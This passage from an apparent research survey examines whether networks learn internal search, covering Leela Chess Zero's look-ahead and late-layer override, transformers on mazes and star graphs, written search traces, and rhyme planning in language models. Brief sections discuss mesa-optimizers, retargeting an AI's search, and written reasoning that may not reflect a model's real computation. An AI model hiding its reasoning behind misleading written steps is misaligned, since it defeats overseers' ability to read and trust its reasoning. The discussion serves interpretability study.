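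The researchers also caution that other designs may learn other algorithms. This network has a grid of numbers that matches the board, and it reuses the same weights in every round. Both features suit a method that grows paths square by square. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 team also each found signs of a plan in a convolutional network without recurrence, but nobody has worked out in similar detail how that network builds it.

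## Checking whether look-ahead decides the move in a chess network

Researchers designed most of the tasks and networks described so far in order to study search or planning. Developers built Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, to win games. Leela is therefore a good test of whether look-ahead also develops in a network built for practical use.

The full engine combines a network with an external search program, but the network is also strong alone, choosing each move in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) mentions a bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search and reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is well below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

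Leela's training did involve search, however. The network learned to imitate the results of Monte Carlo tree search, a program that explores possible continuations of a game with the help of an earlier network. At each position in its tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the program has reached through that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *n* is how many times the program has tried it, and *N* is how many times it has tried all the moves from the same position. The number *c* sets how much weight *P* gets. The program begins with moves the network favors and shifts toward those with a high *Q*. The new network then learns to predict the share of tries each move received.

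Leela's training data includes only these shares, not the search tree. The network could learn to predict them by looking ahead or by accumulating a very large set of heuristics. Because it was trained to match a search program's output, it provides weaker evidence than the Sokoban network does that look-ahead can develop without search in training.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

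The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. To remove puzzles that heuristics could solve, they discarded any in which a much smaller chess network assigned more than 10% probability to one of the player's moves. They also required Leela to assign at least 50% to each of those moves, and the small network to assign at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

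For activation patching, the researchers altered each position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then copied the activations at one square from the altered position into the original run. Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

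They next looked for how this information reaches the first move. Head 12 in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight for this copying to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

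The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from moving information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond that move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

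A probe applied after layer 12 identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights.

Together, these results make a good case for look-ahead, because the interventions show that the network uses the information the probe finds. They don't establish exactly what the network stores, because patching h4 replaces everything stored at that square, which could include simpler facts, such as whether h4 is defended. The result for the piece heads is harder to explain with such facts, since it depends on which piece would be on the square two turns later.

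The evidence also comes mostly from one type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. When the reply landed elsewhere, its square had no unusual influence. That is surprising for a process that follows a line of play, though Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles.

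They also point out that they tested look-ahead only along a single line. They did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which it would have to do to count as searching.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to later moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had low accuracy, though higher than on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

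The effect was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player continued on another square, and weak when the player recaptured. This was true for both the first three moves and moves three to five. Head 12 in layer 12 took part at both distances, so the network seems to reuse some components for different distances.

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, each leading to a different third move. Leela gave each first move a probability of around one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move.

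This resembles the test proposed earlier for comparison of alternatives. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering the probability of one of two leading moves tends to raise the other's. The experiment still suggests that the network represents both lines and that each affects the score of its own first move. The network may compare the lines only by picking the higher score at the end. That could still be search in the basic sense if the scores reflect where the lines lead. Cruz is more cautious and says the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

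Cruz also noticed that head 12 in layer 12 carried information back along a puzzle's best line even in some puzzles where Leela chose a different move. In those cases the look-ahead mechanism seemed to be working, but it didn't determine the move.

### Reading a move out of every layer

Jenner and colleagues couldn't have found such cases, because they kept only puzzles that Leela solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for these cases systematically using the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer.

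Researchers run the network up to some layer, stop the later layers from adding to the residual stream, and pass the total so far to the part of the network that normally turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. This is harder in Leela because it rescales the total after every addition, so Sandmann and colleagues removed the later additions but kept the rescaling.

Their version requires no extra training. Some other readouts use a small decoder trained to reproduce the network's final answer from each layer. Such a decoder would tend to hide the cases they were looking for, where an earlier layer disagrees with the final answer.

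In one of the puzzles, White can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen on c8. The table shows how the probabilities of this move and of the move Leela plays instead, a capture on a7, change from layer to layer. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| After layer | Queen takes on c8 | Queen takes on a7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 73% |
| 5 | 73% | 3% |
| 9 | 32% | 5% |
| 12 | 62% | 12% |
| 13 | 54% | 23% |
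| 14 | 29% | 64% |

The sacrifice is the top choice after every layer from 3 to 13, but the last layer replaces it with a losing capture on a7. Leela's second output, which predicts the result of the game, gives White a 100% chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 99% chance of losing after the capture.

Readouts from later layers generally play better chess. In a tournament among the readouts, the one from layer 11 was rated 1117, the one from layer 13 was rated 1670, and the full network was rated 2268. The middle layers so play weakly overall, though they sometimes choose a good move that the full network misses.

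### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the correct first move ranked first after some earlier layer but not after the final one. They call these forgotten puzzles. They kept only puzzles in which the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding moves had been played, which shows that the network could follow the winning line after the line had started.

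A weak player can also choose the right move for a bad reason. About 77% of the solutions were checks and 78% were captures, and the early layers often favor such moves anyway. A puzzle also counted as forgotten if just one layer happened to rank the right move first. So the readout alone can't show that the network found these solutions by looking ahead.

The researchers therefore repeated the 2024 tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. In 62% of the puzzles, the attention weight that links the third move to the first mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

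They also tested whether look-ahead produced the answer in the earlier layers. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13, then cut that one attention weight. The right move dropped from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other weights in the head. Also cutting the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes.

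There is thus good evidence that look-ahead operates in most of the forgotten puzzles, but there is direct evidence that it produced the intermediate answer in only a substantial minority of those tested. The earlier layers also gave the right move a lower probability than the queen sacrifice suggests, with a median of 26% after layer 13.

Much of the change happens at the end of the network. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the small network that follows that step must have replaced the move.

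### Steering against safe play

The solutions Leela drops are usually risky. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the forgotten puzzles Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected the late layers favor safe play, which is a good heuristic in most positions.

They measured this with the evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of a rival engine whose programmers wrote its rules for judging positions by hand. One term measures the safety of the player's own king, for example. The preference of layer ℓ for a term *c* is

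Δ*c*_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(*m*) × Δ*c*ₘ

where π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*ₘ is how much that move changes the term. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favored making threats and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favored protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

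To test whether this preference causes the errors, the researchers calculated which change to the activations after layer 13 would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations in the opposite direction while the network solved puzzles. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

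Besides restoring lost answers, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive should raise its score whether or not an earlier layer had found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety terms worked only because they tracked types of move, such as captures and checks. Three of the four terms worked better than that explanation would predict.

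A second check tests more directly whether the last layer overrides an existing answer. Steering at layer 2 also recovered many forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the probability of the right move hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in its log odds appeared in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to have weakened the override more than it strengthened the original solution. Nobody knows yet how the network implements its preference for safety. The steering results come from one network, although forgotten puzzles appear in four other Leela networks.

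### Whether the override is a mistake

One could reply that the last layer's general preference for safety saves more games than it loses. A single forward pass can follow only a few lines a few moves deep, so a sacrifice that looks winning at that depth may fail to a reply outside those lines.

The averages support this reply. The last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, and it helps even on difficult puzzles. Of the 23,601 difficult puzzles that the full network solves, only 76.7% had the right move on top after layer 13, so the last layer corrected about 5,500. It discarded the right move in about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers selected the two sets slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that removing the last layer would do more harm than good.

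However, a rule that helps on average can still be wrong in cases that the network could have recognized. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search program from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network should have learned to output. The program gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average and favored it in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solutions. The safe moves are therefore errors by the standard of Leela's own training. Leela probably makes them because it applies a rule suited to ordinary positions to unusual ones.

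It is less clear how much of the winning line the network had worked out before it made these errors. In the original puzzle positions, it predicted a 21.6% chance of winning for the player on average, which rose to 75.6% after the correct move. If the network had fully worked out the winning line, its estimate before the move might have been higher. But this prediction also comes from the last layer, so the override may have affected it too.

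The full engine corrects most of these errors because its search program can try the sacrifice and find that it wins. When it examined eight positions, it found the right move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles, and when it examined 2,048, it did so in 99%. Using the move probabilities from layer 13 instead raised the eight-position result to 75%. The override mostly makes the engine search more, but a network playing alone cannot correct the error.

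### Testing for the algorithm and for its control of the output

These results mean that a study of learned search must show both that the network contains an algorithm and that the algorithm controls the output. Jenner and colleagues chose only problems the network solves, which is reasonable for finding an algorithm because researchers know which line of moves to look for. But this choice excludes cases in which something else overrides the algorithm. A fuller study would repeat the interventions on problems the network fails to solve, read out its top-ranked answer after each layer, and report how often the final answer matches the algorithm's.

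The same checks could help explain some failures on mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' network stored a map that probes could read, yet some of its routes went through walls. If an earlier layer ranked a legal step above the illegal one at those points, the later layers would have introduced the error, and the map might be accurate. More generally, a network that gives a wrong answer on a new graph may still have found the right one in an earlier layer.

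Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search faces a related difficulty. Even if researchers could give Leela's look-ahead a new goal, the last layer might still suppress the resulting moves whenever they looked unsafe by ordinary chess standards.

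## Comparing search inside the network with search written out as text

Leela's full engine finds many sacrifices that its network alone misses, because the search program can try a line and reject it. A language model can do something similar without a separate program by writing out its attempts. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the text stores intermediate results and the model can repeat a learned routine as many times as the problem requires.

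### One maze, four kinds of answer

Suppose the connection between G and H in the eight-cell maze is closed, the start is B and the goal is H. The table shows four kinds of output a designer could train a network to produce, with ties broken alphabetically.

| Output | What the network writes | Hardest thing a single pass must do |
|---|---|---|
| First step only | C | Find out which neighbor of B leads to H |
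| Path traced back from the goal | H, D, C | Find the next cell along the corridor, and stop beside B |
| Depth-first search with every return written | A, E, F, G, F, E, A, B, C, D, H | Find an unvisited neighbor or, if there is none, the cell the search came from |
| Depth-first search with returns left out | A, E, F, G, C, D, H | At G, find the latest visited cell that still has an unvisited neighbor |

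A network that writes only C has to do the whole search in one pass. If it writes out the search, including every return, it writes eleven cells to find a three-step path, but no pass has to look more than one step away. A longer dead end would add text but would not require looking further ahead.

Each pass still requires some computation. When the search is back at A, for example, the text contains moves from B to A, from A to E and from E back to A. The two-layer network that Ma and Sojoudi constructed finds the way back by canceling the move to E against the return from E, which leaves B as the cell the search first came from. The network also has to check A's other neighbors against all the cells the search has already visited.

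In the simulation, the network needed about 20,000 units of idealized training time to learn to move forward from a node that also had an edge back to its parent. It chose correctly in all other test positions after about 40 units. The edge back adds to the parent's score, which makes the network too likely to turn back. In a maze that allows movement in both directions, every cell after the start has such an edge.

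### Tracing paths back from the goal

Xu and colleagues tested the second kind of output on star graphs. When they had to answer directly, none of their Qwen models had learned to find the first node of arms longer than five steps. The researchers then trained four of them to write the whole arm, starting from the goal. All four learned this within about 20 training updates. Their average accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, was 0.99 or 1.00 at every length tested, including 20 steps, where a ten-arm star has 201 nodes.

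The small transformer, which had learned only three steps when answering directly, solved 20-step stars with two to five arms but none with ten. It also failed on four-step stars with ten arms but solved six-step ones, so these failures don't seem to depend on length.

Xu and colleagues call this method backtracking, although it never returns from a dead end. In the star with the arm 7, 5, 2, 8, a model given the goal 8 writes 8, 2, 5. At each step, the model has to find the edge that joins the current node to a node other than the previous one. At the last step, it also has to detect that 5 is next to the start, 7.

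The comparison changes two things at once. Writing out the search gives a model more forward passes, and the training examples show it which method to use. The instructions to the language models also described the method. The models that answered directly had neither advantage.

Gradually removing the written steps partly separates the effect of showing the method from the effect of the extra passes, because the small transformer had learned the method but had to carry it out in one pass. It got no further than six steps, and only with two arms. At seven steps its accuracy was zero for every number of arms, even though naming a random neighbor of the start would have been right half the time with two arms. So for this network, showing the method helps a little, but most of the improvement requires the extra passes.

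The experiments don't include the opposite condition, in which a model can write anything but gets feedback only on its final answer. This condition would test whether models discover a written method on their own.

### Depth-first search on larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues tested depth-first search written without the steps back to earlier nodes. In one of their examples, the edges are 8 → 4, 4 → 1, 8 → 3, 3 → 6 and 2 → 3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. The search has visited 8, 4 and 1, and 1 is a dead end. The network has to answer 3, because it is the only unvisited child of a visited node.

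Networks with three layers learned this task at every graph size tested, which suggests that the number of layers needed doesn't grow with the graph. But learning became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they had no overall advantage.

The researchers also tried splitting each step in two. The network first selects a visited node that has an unvisited child (8 in the example), then names one of those children (3). On large graphs, networks were good at selecting the node but poor at naming a child, possibly because selecting means choosing from the list of visited nodes, while naming a child means finding the right edge in the whole graph and checking that the node at its other end is unvisited.

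Ordinary random graphs rarely require a search to go back over many visited nodes, so they provide few training examples of this. Inserting blank tokens at random places in the list of visited nodes taught a seven-layer network to go back much farther. This is simpler than using the balanced graphs that single-pass search required, but it didn't make larger graphs easier to learn.

Why did writing solve the problem so completely for Xu and colleagues and not for Saparov and colleagues? The number of nodes can't be the whole explanation, since even the small transformer traced paths in stars with 101 nodes. The tasks differ in at least three other ways:

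- Tracing an arm back from the goal never involves a choice, and the network only has to avoid the node it has just left. In depth-first search, a node may have several children, and the network has to compare each with the full list of visited nodes.
- After a dead end, the network in Saparov and colleagues' experiment has to find the right place to resume in a single pass. Writing out every return would divide this into smaller steps.
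- A 20-step trace gives a network 20 correct nodes to learn from. Saparov and colleagues' examples each ask for only one.

The Qwen models also had a lot of earlier training, which probably helped them learn so quickly. Earlier training can't explain the small transformer's success, because that network started from random weights. Training the same network on the same graphs, once with the returns written out and once without, would show how much writing them out matters.

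### Networks trained on records of a search

In 2024, before long written reasoning became routine in leading language models, two projects trained networks to write out the steps of a search. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta recorded what A\* did on each problem and trained transformers to reproduce the record and then write the solution. For the route from B to H, with the connection between G and H still closed, such a record would look like this:

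```
create B 0 3
close  B 0 3
create A 1 4
create C 1 2
close  C 1 2
create D 2 1
close  D 2 1
create H 3 0
close  H 3 0
plan   B C D H
```

"Create" means that A\* adds a cell to its list of cells to visit, and "close" means that it has visited the cell. The numbers are the steps taken so far and the estimated steps remaining. Cell A is on the list, but A\* never visits it.

The networks reproduced records thousands of tokens long without error in more than 90% of test mazes. Networks trained to write only the solution did much worse with 100,000 training examples or fewer, though more data narrowed the gap.

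The researchers then trained a network to search with fewer steps than A\*. They had it write 32 records for each Sokoban puzzle in the training set, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained it further on those records. After three rounds, the resulting network, which they called Searchformer, wrote records that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*. The table gives the share of 200 new Sokoban puzzles that each network solved optimally.

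| Parameters | What the network writes | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | Solution only | 86.8% |
| 45 million | A\* record and solution | 90.8% |
| 45 million | Shortened record and solution (Searchformer) | 93.7% |
| 175 million | Solution only | 90.0% |
| 175 million | A\* record and solution | 93.2% |
| 757 million | Solution only | 92.2% |

On these puzzles, writing the record helped by only three or four percentage points at a given size. A network can evidently solve most of them without writing out a search, perhaps by relying on heuristics. Writing the record helped far more on star graphs, where direct answers were no better than guessing on paths longer than a few steps.

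The result also doesn't mean that Searchformer found a better algorithm than A\* in general, because the comparison is with a version of A\* that uses a simple distance estimate, the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. A better estimate would shorten A\*'s records too. Searchformer also runs a whole forward pass for every token, and it may write fewer steps because the network has learned to recognize unpromising branches during those passes. In that case, some of the search has moved from the text back into the network.

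The other project, *Stream of Search (SoS)* by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), trained a language model from scratch on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Simple search programs produced the training examples, which deliberately included wrong turns. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57% of the 500,000 examples reached the target.

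Suppose the numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15 and the target is 26. Dividing 84 by 14 gives 6, but no combination of 6, 2 and 15 makes 26, so the player has to go back. One solution is 84 − 2 × (14 + 15). If results must be positive whole numbers, there are 21 possible first moves. A model that writes only correct solutions has to pick a good one immediately, while a model trained on failed attempts as well can try another move if the first one fails.

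Training on these searches raised accuracy by 25% compared with training only on optimal solutions. After further training, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search programs could solve. Saparov and colleagues point out that networks trained to imitate search in this and similar studies still performed worse than the algorithms they imitated. They add that these studies didn't test whether larger models or more training would match those algorithms.

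Later work tried to improve the searches that such models learn from. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) inserts a correct intermediate result into a model's Countdown search, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue from there. If the model doesn't explore the next correct step, the procedure repeats. The finished search still contains the model's wrong steps but eventually reaches the solution.

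### Keeping several nodes in one vector

When a model writes a token, it commits to one choice. It can instead feed a vector of its activations back in as the next input. One such vector can hold several frontier nodes at once, which are nodes the search has reached but not yet explored. Ma and Sojoudi mention a 2025 analysis by Zhu and co-authors that applies this kind of reasoning to reachability, the problem of determining whether a path leads from one node to another.

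In the eight-cell maze, for example, each cell can be represented by a vector with a 1 in that cell's position and 0 everywhere else. A vector with 0.5 in A's position and 0.5 in C's then represents both cells. If each pass replaces every cell in the vector with its unvisited neighbors, a search from B goes as follows.

| Pass | Cells in the vector |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C |
| 2 | D, E |
| 3 | F, H |

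The search inside the network is breadth-first, with one round per pass, and it reaches the goal, H, after three passes, while the written depth-first search takes eleven. The vectors show that H is three steps away but not which step to take first, because the third vector no longer records which branch led to H. Searching from H solves this problem here, since the search reaches D and then C, which is the first step from B.

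The method has drawbacks. If the frontier had 100 equally weighted cells, each would have only 1% of the total weight, and the network would have to keep them all distinct. People also can't read such a vector the way they can read a list of cells.

It is unclear whether models would develop this way of reasoning by themselves. Coconut, a 2024 method by Hao and co-authors, gradually replaces written reasoning with vectors. Xu and colleagues object that methods like this rely on knowing something about the required computation in advance, such as how many hidden steps it takes or where they should go.

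### Where the search happens

A network that writes out a depth-first search may only be able to find an unvisited neighbor or the way back in any one pass. Researchers who examined a single pass would find a simple rule, although the network and its text together explore a branch, reject it and try another. Searchformer's text also lists alternatives with a score for each. Nobody has found a similar list of scored complete plans inside the Sokoban network.

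The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires a system to search internally, so a system that writes out its search as text qualifies only if the text counts as part of the system. Including the text seems reasonable, because the network and its text together determine what the system does. Wentworth's proposal would also apply differently to such a system, because the goal is written in the input and is easy to change. Changing it redirects the system only if the network actually uses the written goal and search to reach its answer.

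A written search may not describe the computation that produced the answer. When Lehnert and colleagues selected shorter written searches, they checked that each ended in an optimal solution, not that every step was valid. A network could pass this check by leaving out steps it had worked out internally, or by writing a faulty search and finding the solution some other way.

Xu and colleagues cite work by Emmons and co-authors (2025) that suggests written reasoning tends to reflect a model's real reasoning when the model can't solve the task without it. This is plausible for 20-step stars, which none of the models tested could solve in one pass, but less convincing for three-step stars, which the models can solve without writing. Even necessary text may not mean what it appears to mean. The tree-climbing transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied stored pieces of paths at the positions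 of commas, and a language model could likewise store unrelated information at the positions of ordinary words.

Changing the text partway through would test whether a model relies on what it has written. In the star with arms 7-3-9-1, 7-5-2-8 and 7-6-4-0, a model with the goal 8 should write 8, 2, 5. After the model writes 8 and 2, a researcher could replace the 2 with 9. If the model then writes 3, it is relying on the text. If it still writes 5, it has found the correct arm some other way. A model should depend more on the text once the path is too long for it to solve in one pass.

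## Judging what the small experiments say about large language models

Researchers study mazes and star graphs mainly to learn about systems that plan in the real world, including large language models. But results from small networks may not apply to a language model, which might search where small networks don't, or fail to search on problems much like the ones they solve.

### What path-finding tasks leave out

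A typical path-finding task makes five things easy to specify that ordinary planning does not.

| Path-finding task | Ordinary planning | Where an experiment drops the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lists every connection | The planner has to recall or work out what each action leads to | Tong and colleagues' grid maps, which the network stores in its weights |
| There are few enough states to list | Circumstances combine into far too many states | Sokoban and chess |
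| The goal is one marked node | The goal is a description that many outcomes could meet | Rhyming couplets, where any suitable word can end the line |
| The network trains on one task | A language model learns a huge number of tasks together | Tests of pretrained language models |
| An answer is right or wrong | Some plans are better than others | Leela's training, which gives each move a share of the search program's tries |

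The first assumption affects which method a network learns. Li and McClelland's networks learned to read new graphs only when the input listed the edges. A language model planning a trip mostly relies on facts in its weights, so we may learn little about its planning by studying an algorithm for reading edge lists.

A large number of possible positions rules out some search algorithms entirely. A Sokoban level with an empty 8-by-8 interior and four boxes has about 38 million. Path merging couldn't work there, because it needs a place in the input for every node, and each position would be a node. The Sokoban network can still plan because it stores pushes at individual squares instead of listing positions of the whole game.

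A marked goal also lets a model work backward from it, as several of the path-finding transformers do. Someone who wants a cheap vacation somewhere warm has no single endpoint to trace back from until they choose a destination.

The last two assumptions may make the small tasks harder to learn than real ones. On a star graph, a network that traces most of the arm gets no credit, while a mediocre travel plan still has some value and can be improved. Xu and colleagues call star graphs "a lower bound on difficulty" because they contain no heuristic shortcuts. But they say that theorem proving and code generation often provide local hints that might let a model partly get around the problem. If those hints help, a model could fail on star graphs and still plan well in practice, so star graphs aren't a lower bound in every respect.

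### The argument from proof search

The best argument for using path-finding as a proxy is that it is equivalent to finding proofs in a very simple logic. Saparov and colleagues give an example with these rules:

- If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded.
- If Alice is warm-blooded, she can shiver.
- If Alice is a mammal, she has fur.
- If Alice has fur, she sheds.
- If Alice is a bird, she is warm-blooded.

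The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. Each statement is a node and each rule is a one-way edge. Two edges lead out of "mammal", and the correct next step is "warm-blooded", because the other branch ends at shedding.

Almost any richer logic contains this one. Saparov and colleagues conclude that a model has to solve this task if it is to have any chance of generalizing to more complex reasoning. Writing out the proof one step at a time doesn't necessarily help, because in the worst case the model still has to search within a single pass to avoid a wrong turn. (A model that can write out failed attempts and return from them has another option.)

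The argument works in only one direction, because a network that finds every path in a graph might still be unable to combine conditions. For example, the rule "if Alice is cold and wet, she shivers" requires both conditions, so it doesn't correspond to a single edge.

Even in the direction where the argument works, it concerns reasoning reliably on every problem of this kind. A model could fall short of that and still do well on most proofs that people care about. In the example, shivering is obviously related to body temperature, so a heuristic based on meaning would pick "warm-blooded" without following either branch.

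The natural-language version of the experiment removes such hints by using invented words like "wumpus". Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on these sentences, with one token for each word or punctuation mark. As with the numbered graphs, the networks had more difficulty learning as the graphs grew. This result is weak evidence about language models, because these networks were trained on no other English. It also doesn't show transfer between formats, because separate networks were trained on the sentences and the numbers.

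Evidence from pretrained models supports the same conclusion but is older. Ma and Sojoudi cite a 2023 study in which Saparov and He found that language models were "greedy reasoners" that struggled when a proof branched.

### Early tests and a search through rooms

An informal test of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo was meant to measure internal search without inspecting the models' weights or activations. Each question listed several options and asked which had the highest value. For example, option A might be the third digit of 321, option B the first digit of 213 and option C the second digit of 231. The values are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C.

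Both models, now several generations old, did best when they explained their reasoning first. When they had to answer with only a letter, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the list, but neither model had any if the instructions came after it. With the instructions first, a model can work out each value as it reads that option, using the same weights each time, and then only has to pick the largest. With the instructions last, it has to compute and compare all the values in the final few positions. But GPT-4-turbo also had trouble finding even a single value in that condition, so it may have failed before comparing them.

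In *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The prompt described a small tree of connected rooms, two steps deep, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about a path from the lobby to a goal room.

In the smaller model, the final position attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and more to rooms on the wrong path in only three. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, then shifted to the correct answer around layer 19.

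Eberle and colleagues then checked whether the models used standard search algorithms. At each layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar representations as that layer's "step" and compared the resulting sequence with every possible breadth-first and depth-first search of the tree. On average, 18% of steps matched in order for breadth-first search and 24% for depth-first search. The larger model gave similar results. They suggest that the models gradually direct attention toward the correct path instead of searching exhaustively.

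The poor match is weak evidence against search in general. The comparison assumes that each layer performs one step, so a network that merges lists of reachable nodes would probably fail it too, even though it covers every branch. The researchers also found that representations changed smoothly from layer to layer, with no clear steps, so it's doubtful that the extracted sequence means much. They didn't intervene on the attention patterns, and a two-step tree requires very little search.

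### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poetry provides better evidence of planning. In a 2025 Anthropic study, the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, as the researchers initially expected.

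Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The features came from a tool related to sparse autoencoders. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". This changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

This resembles the test for comparing alternatives, because weakening the model's first choice made it switch to the second. But the model only had to choose between two words that rhymed and suited the subject, without following a chain of consequences for each.

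According to Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), when the Anthropic researchers injected a planned word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude, so they have turned to open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen separate two requirements for planning. Forward planning requires that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to write that word. Backward planning requires that the same representation also shape the words before it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", which might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. This would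 be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" first no matter what the capital was.

Their simplest test of both was the choice between "a" and "an". Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and multiplying those features by five made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. Neither edit had much effect when the answer was "a", so the models seem to use "a" by default and need the plan only to produce "an". In a comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher involved in the Anthropic work described Claude's similar choice of "An" before "astronomer" as "very, very small scale planning".

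Couplets gave weaker evidence of planning. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly by a method closer to improvisation. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of the new line and had the model finish it under the same edit. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme than when it finished the original line, so the changes to the preceding words had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

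Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, which studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Editing the activations at one position near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also gave each model second lines it had written, with the first line and the last word removed. All the models completed these lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, starting at 1 billion parameters.

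That claim seems too strong. For each edit, they used whichever position worked best, either the line break or the last word before it, which contains the sound to be matched. If a model attends to that word when producing the rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen's models did, an edit there will change the rhyme even if the model never planned one. The completion test is better evidence, but some of its effect could come from the poem's subject. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which "light" completes naturally.

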